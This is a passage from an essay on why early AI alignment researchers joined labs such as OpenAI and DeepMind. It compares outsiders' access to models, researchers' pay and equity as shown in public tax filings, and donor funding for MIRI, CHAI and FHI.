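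OpenAI set up a separate programme for academics but began with "a very limited number of researchers". By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Alignment researchers outside OpenAI could apply but had no special priority.

The same month, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that only Microsoft would have access to the underlying code (Cai, 2020). Everyone else still had to use the interface, and most had to wait for access. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, 17 months after the launch (OpenAI, 2021).

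Outsiders could also use some large models. When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it acknowledged that others had already released larger models. Google's T5 had up to 11 billion parameters, more than the model in OpenAI's Reddit experiment. T5 had a different design, but a university group could have tried to teach it to summarise from human feedback in 2020. OpenAI also published the labellers' comparisons and the 1.3-billion-parameter models from its Reddit work, but not the 6.7-billion-parameter ones.

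No open model was nearly as capable as GPT-3, however, so researchers who wanted to study what was new about it had no good substitute. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said GPT-3 had been much more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark.

### What each kind of access allows

Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can still measure how often a model makes false or biased statements, search for prompts that make it misbehave, or have two copies debate a question in front of a human judge. They can also do a limited version of learning from human feedback by asking for twenty answers and using a separate reward model to choose the best. This improves the answers people see but leaves the underlying model unchanged.

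The provider can also change the model in the middle of a study. OpenAI advertised constant upgrades as a benefit to customers in 2020, but they could make it hard for a researcher to repeat an experiment from the month before.

Fine-tuning through an interface lets a researcher change a model by supplying examples for the provider to train it on. OpenAI's 2020 announcement included training on customers' examples and learning from feedback by users or hired labellers. With this access, an outsider could test whether a few thousand careful answers make a model more truthful, but couldn't develop a new training method. They could use the reward formula from the Reddit experiment, for example, only if the provider had built it into the service.

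Interpretability research usually requires a model's weights. A network turns text or an image into its output through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. To find out what one part detects, researchers record its activations on many inputs or make pictures as Olah did. They may also switch the part off and see what the model can no longer do. None of this is possible when a model returns only text. Solaiman and colleagues listed analyzing activations among the scientific uses of models such as GPT-2. From November 2019 anyone could do this on the full version of GPT-2, but nobody outside the lab could do it on GPT-3.

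A model's final weights aren't enough to study how a behaviour develops during training. A researcher also needs copies of the model saved along the way, and preferably the text it had been trained on by each point. Labs rarely released either.

Some alignment research needed no access to the target model. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that an attacker could train a separate network on the same data and find adversarial examples for it. Those images often fooled the original classifier too, and similar attacks worked on game-playing agents. A university group could therefore use its own networks to study the same weakness as Olsson's team at Google Brain.

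So the access gap mattered most for interpretability and new training methods, and then only if the results depended on the size of the model. Olah came to believe that they did. In an interview after he left OpenAI for Anthropic, a company that builds large models and studies their safety, he argued that it was necessary to work with the largest models, according to 80,000 Hours' notes. That would be a good reason to stay in a lab in 2021, but it explains less convincingly why he joined Google Brain in 2015, when outsiders could download the networks he studied.

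### Engineers, shared tools and nearby experts

From the start, labs also offered engineering support, which outsiders couldn't get from released code or weights. At DeepMind, research engineers worked alongside the researchers. Leike described them as very good at building models, tweaking them and making them work, which left researchers more time for conceptual questions. He spent much of his day reading papers, talking to colleagues and deciding what to work on next. Doctoral students usually had to write and debug their code alone.

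Lab employees could also see work before it was published, which Leike called one of the perks of DeepMind. When he was interviewed, many of his colleagues were excited about StarCraft, a strategy game. DeepMind had released its StarCraft research environment so that outsiders could work on the game, but outsiders could not hear which approaches had failed that week or adjust their plans months before a paper came out.

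Leike said that two well-known professors sat across from him in the open-plan office and that he could put questions to world experts on many topics. He was describing a job he already had, and Wiblin had prompted him by suggesting that his colleagues must be "insanely smart". Still, such advice can save a researcher months. Researchers at Oxford and Berkeley were missing less than most outsiders, because both universities had eminent professors too and FHI's researchers met DeepMind's every week.

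OpenAI's teams shared tools. By June 2020, many teams were using the company's own API so that they could concentrate on machine learning instead of on running a model across many machines. Outside customers with access to the same API got part of that benefit, but they couldn't talk in person with the people who had built it.

These advantages already existed when Leike and Christiano joined, so they probably explain more about the years before 2019 than withheld models do. They are also hard to separate from money, because a nonprofit with a much larger budget could have hired research engineers if it could find them and match the labs' pay.

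### How outsiders responded

In July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened the API, Leahy and others started EleutherAI, an online volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It assembled a large public collection of training text called the Pile. It then released GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) in March 2021, GPT-J (6 billion) in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) in February 2022. Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, now argued that safety researchers needed open models to study.

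EleutherAI's largest model had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, but outside researchers could examine its internals, which they couldn't do with GPT-3. In 2023 the group released Pythia, a family of models, with more than 150 saved copies of each from different points in its training. Outsiders could use these copies to study how a behaviour had developed, which the final weights alone would not show.

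Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit, chose research it could do through an interface to a model. It began by testing whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small pieces, with each person seeing only one. If this worked, a person might be able to check an AI system's reasoning step by step, even on a question too difficult to judge as a whole. Ought later gave some of the steps to language models, including GPT-3, in a research assistant called Elicit. The work depended on what a model wrote and how people combined the answers, so Ought didn't need GPT-3's weights.

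EleutherAI and Ought both made useful contributions from outside the labs, but they had to fit their research to what they could build or what OpenAI would sell, while researchers at OpenAI could test ideas about GPT-3's activations on the model itself.

### How much access should outsiders have?

People outside OpenAI disagreed from the start about whether it should release GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered how others might misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Gokaslan and colleagues thought that withholding it achieved little, because many other people could replicate it. They also argued that defenders needed large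 models to counter the text such models produced.

The evidence from GPT-2 mostly favoured release. By November 2019 OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it said it couldn't know about every threat. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91 and the next largest, already public, scored 6.72, so holding back the largest offered little extra protection. But terrorists, as well as alignment researchers, can retrain a released model. Middlebury researchers showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 on extremist writing to produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

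A lab that hasn't published a model's weights can still give a few outside researchers deep access under contract, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended independent audits during a staged release and suggested that a neutral board, rather than the lab, should choose who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the lab might fear losing their access if they reported something unflattering. Auditors would also need enough time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimated that substantial research into a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

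The risk of leaks is a serious objection to giving outside researchers access to a model. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A lab could reduce that risk by letting outside researchers inspect a model on the lab's own machines, but its engineers would have to set up and supervise this access. For GPT-3 in 2020, the staff time and the model's commercial value together were probably a bigger obstacle than the danger of admitting a handful of alignment researchers.

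### Access in 2026

Outsiders can now inspect models much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of model capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026); an earlier Epoch estimate had put the lag at three months.

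For comparison, researchers waited about two years for an open model the size of GPT-3, until Meta offered them the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model in May 2022. The four-month lag is an average across many tests and can be longer for a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

Outside researchers who need to examine a particular closed model can't use an open one instead, so they still depend on the company that made it. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which reopened to applications in February 2025, gives API credits for work on responsible deployment, AI's effects on society and ways to reduce risks. It especially encourages applications from researchers who are early in their careers or have little funding. Anthropic has offered similar support for safety research. OpenAI's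 credits let researchers run many more experiments through the API, but don't give them access to the model's weights.

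## How large was the difference in pay?

Every sizeable American nonprofit must file a Form 990, a public annual tax return that lists its spending and highest-paid staff. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in 2016, so its pay became public, unlike DeepMind's and Google's. That year it paid $1.9 million to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its research director, $808,243 to Ian Goodfellow and $425,000 to Pieter Abbeel, according to data from OpenAI's forms in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Metz (2018) noted in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* that all three figures included signing bonuses.

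All three men were well known before they joined OpenAI. Sutskever had helped to create the image classifier AlexNet, Goodfellow had invented a way for machines to generate convincing fake photographs, and Abbeel was a Berkeley robotics professor on leave. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that hiring a star also brings an employer publicity and the people the star attracts. OpenAI had no such reason to pay a premium for a recent graduate who wanted to work on safety.

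### What OpenAI paid everyone else

OpenAI spent $7,056,443 on pay and benefits in 2016 and employed 52 people, a mean of about $135,700 per person. The three stars received 44 per cent of the money, and the mean for the other 49 people was about $80,000.

That is well below what OpenAI paid for a full year's work, because many of the 49 joined partway through the year. Eight people received Elon Musk's message of congratulations when OpenAI launched in December 2015, and it had 40 to 45 staff a year later. (The 52 probably include interns and people who had already left.) If the staff grew steadily, OpenAI paid for about 25 full years of work in 2016, and the stars accounted for a little over two of those years. The remaining $3.9 million then comes to roughly $170,000 per full year of work, including benefits.

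This estimate is close to what OpenAI was offering at the time. In February 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman described the pay scheme in an email to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and is collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. New recruits got a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000. The bonus depended on a performance review and could be nothing or well above $125,000. Members of the founding team had a salary of $275,000, the same figure the form shows for one of them, John Schulman.

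The forms also give an upper limit on the safety researchers' pay. A nonprofit must name its officers and its five highest-paid other employees, so anyone not listed earned less than the fifth. In 2016 the fifth was Diederik Kingma, with $172,917. Dario Amodei had joined by August and isn't listed, so he received less than that for his part of the year. In 2017 the fifth-highest figure was $424,231. Paul Christiano and Catherine Olsson were on the staff that year and aren't listed, so both earned less. In 2018 Amodei was fifth, with $384,167, and Christiano and Daniel Ziegler, who aren't listed, must have earned less.

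The average for 2017 is a better guide to ordinary pay than those high ceilings. OpenAI reported staff costs of $15,775,142 that year, and Sutskever gave the headcount in July as 55. Excluding the nine people named on the form, the cost per employee was about $250,000, of which about $226,000 was wages and the rest was benefits and payroll taxes. Sebastian Farquhar's figure for a safety researcher in industry, $300,000 a year, is similar and is also a cost rather than a salary. The OpenAI average includes office staff as well as researchers, and the July headcount only approximates the figure for the whole year.

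The forms show much less after 2018 because most employees moved to OpenAI's new capped-profit company. The nonprofit's staff costs fell to $615,645 in 2019 and $881,719 in 2020, according to OpenAI. But a few people stayed partly on the nonprofit's payroll, and the forms list their pay from both bodies. Chris Olah received $286,073 from the nonprofit and $133,485 from related organisations in 2019, a total of about $420,000. Jacob Hilton, who worked on interpretability with Olah, received about $234,000 in 2020. These are the closest figures in the public record to a senior and a junior safety researcher's pay at a lab.

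### MIRI's pay, and how it rose

MIRI's salaries were far lower at the start of the period. Its executive director, Nate Soares, earned $70,000 in both 2016 and 2017, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky earned $122,490 in 2016 and $125,000 in 2017. Employees who are not officers appear on a Form 990 only if they earned more than $100,000. MIRI listed none in either year, so its other research fellows earned no more than that.

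OpenAI paid even its interns at a higher rate. Brockman said they earned $9,000 a month, equivalent to $108,000 a year, and he worried that this was below the market because Google offered about $11,000. MIRI and OpenAI were both in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a lower cost of living doesn't explain the difference.

Soares's $70,000 salary was partly a choice, because MIRI had the money to pay more. In 2017 it took in $3.8 million more than it spent, enough to double the pay of everyone there and still add to its reserves. But a cautious nonprofit has good reason to save some of a windfall, and donors might have disliked large salaries.

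MIRI then began to pay some people much more. Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work on the language Haskell, earned $221,795 in 2018 and $428,513 in 2019. His 2019 pay was the highest at MIRI and slightly more than Olah earned at OpenAI that year. Kmett was an exception. The next-highest-paid employees at MIRI earned between $124,500 and $144,000 that year, and Soares earned $128,290.

By 2020 the difference in pay for younger researchers had become fairly modest. MIRI paid Evan Hubinger, who studied how trained systems might come to pursue their own goals, $149,942, while OpenAI paid Hilton $234,000, about 1.6 times as much. In 2018 Amodei had earned four times Soares's $93,333, although Amodei was one of OpenAI's most senior researchers and Soares ran a much smaller organisation.

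Ziegler's case falls in between. He had offers from OpenAI and MIRI in 2018, but neither salary is public. If OpenAI was still offering its 2016 salary and MIRI would have paid him about what its better-paid employees earned in 2019, he would have earned $30,000 to $50,000 a year more at OpenAI before any bonus.

### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind was a British company and had to publish accounts, but these give only totals for the whole staff. It spent £104.8 million on "staff costs and other related costs" in 2016. Business Insider's *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants are willing to spend* (2017) put the number of staff at 500 to 600. That gives £175,000 to £210,000 per employee, or very roughly $235,000 to $285,000 at 2016 exchange rates.

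These figures are too high to be average salaries because the total also covered travel, hardware, software and other support, which the accounts didn't separate from pay.

The total doubled from £200 million in 2017 to £400 million in 2018, according to eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018). Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* puts the 2018 figure at £398 million. The total reached £468 million in 2019, and DeepMind had around 1,000 staff worldwide when those accounts came out, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. That works out to about £468,000 per employee, more than twice the figure for 2016.

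A new safety researcher's salary is unlikely to have doubled in three years. DeepMind was hiring senior scientists who could ask for more than $1 million a year, and a few hundred highly paid people can raise the average a great deal. The "related costs" may also have grown faster than pay.

Brockman told Musk that DeepMind had offered "John", evidently Schulman, $250,000 a year in total, and that he thought he could easily have got $300,000. Schulman was a strong candidate from Berkeley's doctoral programme, so the offer was probably near the top of what a new researcher could expect, but it covered only one person's pay and no hardware.

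### The same researcher in four posts

Someone finishing a doctorate in 2016 might have considered OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI or a university. At Oxford, where FHI was based, the usual grade for a first research post paid about £31,000 to £38,000 a year. FHI could appoint people to a higher grade, so some of its researchers earned more.

| Post | Yearly figure | What kind of figure it is | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
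| New researcher at OpenAI, 2016 | $175,000, plus a bonus of $125,000 that depended on performance | Salary and bonus in the standard offer | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| All OpenAI staff except the nine named, 2017 | About $250,000 | Average cost per employee | OpenAI; ProPublica |
| New researcher at DeepMind, about 2015 | $250,000 | Total pay offered to one person | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| All DeepMind staff, 2016 | £175,000–£210,000 | Average cost per employee | Business Insider |
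| Research fellow at MIRI, 2016 | Under $100,000 | Ceiling on salary, inferred from the form | ProPublica |
| First research post at Oxford, 2016 | About £31,000–£38,000 ($42,000–$51,000) | Salary scale | University grade |

OpenAI's salary was at least 1.75 times what a MIRI research fellow earned, and at least three times with the full bonus. The salary alone was about 3.5 to 4 times the pay on the Oxford scale.

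Jan Leike's move from FHI to DeepMind in late 2016 may therefore have brought the largest pay rise of any move in this period. Neither salary is public. If he was on the ordinary Oxford scale and DeepMind offered him what it had offered Schulman, his income rose to five or six times what it had been. Even half of Schulman's offer would have more than doubled his income.

The gap was just as wide for people who left doctoral programmes. The US National Science Foundation's well-known graduate fellowship paid $34,000 a year at the time. Over the four to seven years that Ziegler might have spent on a doctorate, he would have earned $560,000 to $990,000 more on OpenAI's 2016 salary than on that stipend, before tax and without any bonus. A doctorate can raise later earnings, but it was unlikely to make up that difference when a lab would hire him without one.

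### Offers from richer companies

OpenAI's pay looks much less generous compared with what Google and Facebook offered. People who worked for large technology companies, or had discussed jobs with them, told Metz that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. A new recruit at OpenAI who earned the full bonus would have been at the bottom of that range.

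For better-known researchers the difference was larger, as Brockman's email to Musk shows:

| Researcher | Company | Yearly pay or offer, as Brockman described it |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook's AI lab | About $1.25 million, a spoken offer with no letter |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000 in current pay, much of it stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, current pay |
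| People Apple was recruiting | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top |

Brockman was asking Musk how much to offer, so he had some reason to stress how much rivals paid, and he heard about most of these offers from the candidates. But he was writing in private to someone who would be paying the new hires, and the figures are consistent with what Metz reported two years later.

The founders knew from the start that they couldn't match such offers. They wrote in their draft launch announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a "massive" counter-offer, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore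 counter-offers. Altman reported that the team was in good spirits and felt DeepMind couldn't claim to be doing the right thing.

Two months later Brockman asked whether to raise the offers to Tulloch and Goodfellow. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about so large a pay cut. Goodfellow had said that money wasn't his main concern, but the Bay Area was expensive and he wanted to be sure he could buy a house. Musk told Brockman to offer more. OpenAI had planned to give Goodfellow the founding team's terms, but it paid him $808,243 for about ten months, more than Google had been paying him for a full year. He still went back to Google after 11 months.

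Sutskever told Metz that he had "turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted at OpenAI, and that others had done the same. Some of the emails support him. Brockman mentioned the numbers Google had "thrown" at Sutskever, and in August 2017 he argued that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned there. Brockman's statements are not independent evidence, since he was Sutskever's co-founder and was negotiating alongside him over shares in a planned company. Still, Sutskever's pay at OpenAI fell from $1.9 million in 2016 to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018. Most of the 2016 figure must have been a one-off payment, but someone who mainly wanted a high salary would not have stayed for the third year.

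OpenAI continued to compete with other employers over pay. Its directors compared top managers' salaries with pay elsewhere when setting them, according to *Schedule O*, an attachment to the 2018 form. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp".

A researcher who moved from Oxford or MIRI to OpenAI could expect a large pay rise, while one who came from Google could expect a pay cut. Someone who cared mostly about money and had skills that Facebook wanted would have done better to go to Facebook, but the safety researchers may not all have had that option. For Olsson, who came from neuroscience, and Ziegler, who was largely self-taught in machine learning, a lab job in safety may have been among the best-paid research jobs available.

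The argument is weaker for DeepMind and Google Brain. Alphabet could afford the market rate, so a safety researcher there had no obvious reason to accept less than a colleague who worked on something else.

### Equity

Technology companies usually pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or the right to buy them. A start-up that is short of cash can use equity to attract people, though the shares may later be worth a great deal or nothing. A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no shares to give. For this reason, Metz thought that OpenAI's published figures might understate what its researchers could have earned elsewhere.

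OpenAI tried to get round the problem by offering shares in other companies. Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in batches of new start-ups, and OpenAI's first offer letters included 0.25 per cent of each batch the recruit was present for. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk objected that combining stock from one organisation with a salary from another "muddies the alignment of incentives". By February 2016 new recruits could choose to take their $125,000 bonus as stock in Y Combinator or in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

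Brockman explained how he valued the Y Combinator stock. Nobody would be able to sell it for about eight years, so he took 20 per cent off its expected value for each year of waiting. If V is what the stock would eventually fetch, then

V × 0.8⁸ = $125,000

which makes V about $745,000. He rounded this to $750,000 and remarked that it sounded much more impressive than the bonus, though it was hard to value exactly. He didn't know whether anyone on the founding team had taken up a similar choice.

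After OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it could offer employees something closer to ordinary equity. A draft of the announcement, which Altman sent to Musk that March, listed attracting employees with "startup-like equity" as one purpose of the new structure. According to the draft, investors and employees could both earn a return up to a limit that each of them agreed in advance. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in.

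This came too late to have attracted most of the safety researchers who had joined OpenAI by then. Amodei, Olsson and Christiano all arrived when OpenAI had no shares to offer and no settled plan to create any. The leaders discussed a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, but that September they told almost all the staff that it wouldn't happen. By April 2018 Altman was planning equity with a fixed maximum return. Ziegler joined a few months later and could have heard about the idea, but the arrangement didn't exist yet.

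Equity clearly mattered to two of the founders. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their negotiating decisions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Brockman wrote in his journal the same year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" But they were negotiating for large stakes in a company they would help to run, and a safety researcher could expect nothing comparable.

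Brockman's case also shows that a Form 990 can miss a large part of someone's income. OpenAI's form for 2017 lists $264,201 for him. That year Altman also gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of the Altman family office, a private firm that manages the family's wealth, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. There is no sign that any safety researcher received a payment of this kind.

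### What early equity became worth, and pay since then

In May 2026, Brockman told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He had put none of his own money into the company, which investors by then valued at $852 billion (AP, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). A week later, Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026).

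The early safety researchers' stakes are not public, and some may have had none or sold what they had. But a 0.01% stake in a company worth $852 billion is worth $85 million, which is more than MIRI spent in total from 2010 to 2024.

These sums don't explain why people joined OpenAI in 2016 or 2017, when they could not have known that it would have shares, let alone what the shares would be worth. Equity is a more plausible motive for those who joined or stayed after March 2019, but OpenAI had no product then, and Musk, who had left its board, was privately saying it had no chance of keeping up with Google without far more money.

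Cash salaries at the nonprofits have risen a great deal since then. In 2024, the latest year for which MIRI's form is available, it paid Yudkowsky $599,970. Abram Demski, who had joined as a research fellow around 2016 on less than $100,000, received $169,915 plus $132,111 in other compensation. Soares, by then MIRI's president, earned $236,614, more than three times his 2016 salary. OpenAI's form for the same year lists nearly the same pay for its president, Brockman, at $240,176, and almost all of the difference between the two men's compensation was in Brockman's shares.

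## How much money did safety work outside the labs have?

MIRI could raise its salaries after 2016 because donors gave it more money. Nearly every group doing alignment research outside the labs depended on donations or academic grants, and few donors were interested. Some researchers may have joined a lab only because nobody else could afford to hire them.

Sebastian Farquhar's post for AI Impacts gives the most detailed figures for the early years. He estimated that the whole field, labs included, spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. MIRI and FHI did almost all the work in 2014, but by 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme.

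Farquhar started with projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field had pointed out to him. If an organisation also did other things, he estimated what share of its projects counted. He left out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification (checking that software meets its specification), although some of it might help with alignment. He had no budgets for the labs, so he asked some of their researchers and some outsiders how much time each person at the labs spent on safety, and assumed that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. He called his 2017 forecast a very loose guess. All his totals include strategy, ethics and outreach as well as technical research, so much less than the totals was available for hiring technical researchers.

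The labs accounted for a minority of the spending. Farquhar's headcounts suggest they had at most 7 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, who would have cost $2.1 million for a full year. That leaves about $4.5 million spent outside the labs, and the true amount was probably higher because most of DeepMind's safety researchers had only just arrived.

One grant programme produced most of the growth in spending in 2016. In 2015 Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, and FLI awarded about $7 million in its first round. Farquhar assumed that the winners spent 37 per cent of their grants in 2016, or about $2.6 million, which is four-fifths of the year's increase. He expected these grants to end in 2018 and warned of a possible "funding cliff".

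### From 2018 to 2020

Grant records and budgets provide rough figures for continuing the series, but only for work outside the labs. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If its multi-year grants to MIRI, CHAI and FHI are spread evenly over their terms, starting with the year of each award, they come to about $6.8 million in 2018, $8.3 million in 2019 and $7 million in 2020, not counting any new grants that year.

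MIRI budgeted about $4.8 million for 2019, CHAI about $3 million, Ought about $1 million and AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, about $360,000. With $4.5 million for FHI, a year's share of a grant mostly for AI safety, the total comes to $13.6 million.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Whole field, labs included (Farquhar) |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Whole field, labs included (Farquhar) |
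| 2016 | $6.56 million | Whole field, labs included (Farquhar) |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Whole field, labs included (Farquhar's forecast) |
| 2018 | At least $6.8 million | Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, CHAI and FHI |
| 2019 | About $13.6 million | Planned budgets of four groups, plus one grant to FHI |
| 2020 | At least $7 million | Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to MIRI, CHAI and FHI |

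The later rows cover much less than Farquhar's totals, so the apparent fall after 2017 is not real. Broader estimates are higher. 80,000 Hours put spending on AI safety in 2019 at about $40 million, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that $10 million to $50 million went into reducing risks from AI in 2020. The range is wide partly because people disagree about what counts as safety spending. For example, Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI $10 million a year, but most of OpenAI's work was not on safety.

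### What one researcher cost

Farquhar warned that spending might grow faster than research because the labs paid so much. He wrote that if someone left a lightly funded nonprofit job for OpenAI, their cost in his estimates would rise roughly tenfold.

That can't be true of a move from MIRI. By his own figures, MIRI had 7 research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 per fellow. A $300,000 industry researcher therefore cost only 1.2 times as much. The fellows earned under $100,000 each, and the rest of the budget went on other staff and running costs, which a small organisation has to spread over few researchers.

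Hiring more people at MIRI wouldn't have been cheap either. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered granting MIRI $1.5 million a year, enough to add 4 to 6 full-time researchers at $250,000 to $375,000 each a year.

Farquhar's claim is more accurate for smaller posts. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that FLI had given her project $49,310 for a year's work. With a smaller grant from FHI, this was enough to pay a part-time researcher for a little over a year, with some left for workshops and the website. FHI itself spent about £1 million a year and listed around 24 people, but its spending per paid staff member is harder to estimate because some of those listed were associates who may have drawn little or no pay.

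| Post | Yearly cost | $300,000 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellow at MIRI, 2016 | $250,000 | 1.2 |
| Additional researcher at MIRI, 2016 | $250,000–$375,000 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Person listed at FHI, about 2016 | About $51,000 | 5.8 |
| Part-time researcher at AI Impacts, 2015–16 | $49,310 | 6.1 |
| US doctoral student on a national fellowship | $34,000 (stipend only) | 8.8 |

A tenfold rise would require a starting cost of $30,000, close to a doctoral student's stipend. Several people who joined labs came from graduate school, so Farquhar's tenfold figure fits them better than it fits the nonprofit researchers he had in mind.

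The labs' higher costs hardly mattered to donors, though. Alphabet paid for DeepMind's safety team, so each researcher DeepMind hired was one more person working on alignment at no cost to foundations.

### The first grants for academics

Musk's donation paid for the first grant competition to invite mainstream academics to work on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 winning teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre to study AI strategy. The other 36 shared about $5.5 million, an average of roughly $150,000 each for up to three years. Over three years, that is about $50,000 a year, which might support a doctoral student but not a research group.

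FLI could spend $6 million of Musk's money on this round, but only in equal parts over three years. Because some projects lasted only one or two years, it was very hard to use the whole sum. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the foundation added $1,186,000 because FLI had more good proposals than it could fund. That was enough to pay for every proposal the panel had placed in its strongest group.

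In 2015 the funding gap, the shortfall between the money that good projects could use and the money donors supplied, was about $1.2 million. This is a rare direct measurement, but it counts only what people asked for, and FLI had told finalists that bids below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the application was long and the likely reward small. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included rather little deep learning, the method behind the labs' success.

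Paul Christiano was one of the winners. He proposed to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved, so that people could keep control without approving every decision. This is close to his later work at OpenAI. He had therefore found outside money for his research before he joined a lab, although a project grant offers much less security than a job.

### Why MIRI got $500,000 and not $3 million

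Open Philanthropy spent much of 2016 deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked for MIRI's best recent work and received four papers and one unpublished result, all on the mathematics of reliable agents. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers. Four of the foundation's technical advisers also reviewed them: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's AI programme, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research plans.

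The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, though one admired a paper on machine-checked proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had much more time to discuss it.

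The foundation decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave it $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) still called this the largest grant it had ever received, and planned to ask other donors to fill the remaining funding gap.

MIRI was short of money partly because the foundation, which could afford the larger grant, didn't think the research was worth it. Two of the four advisers, Amodei and Olah, worked at labs, and Christiano joined OpenAI within months. Their employers may have shaped their views, but Christiano, who knew the subject best, was the most favourable to MIRI.

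Open Philanthropy already believed that safety researchers would probably do more good at a top AI lab, because its advisers thought safety research should stay close to the most advanced AI work. It counted in MIRI's favour that MIRI generally didn't draw people away from places like the labs. Many researchers may have held the same belief. If so, that belief would explain both why they went to labs and why nonprofits had small budgets, and the small budgets would not have caused the moves.

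The foundation soon gave MIRI more money. An outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's unpublished result on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. In February 2019 it gave a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

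### CHAI and FHI

Stuart Russell would not have opened CHAI without a large new grant. He had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. He had already committed most of this money. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years and knew of no other donor likely to offer a substantial sum soon.

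Russell thought CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant supplied $1.1 million a year. The foundation estimated a 50 per cent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending $2 million a year and have a fairly good reputation. CHAI planned a budget of about $3 million for 2019, well above that level but less than half of what Russell had hoped it would eventually spend.

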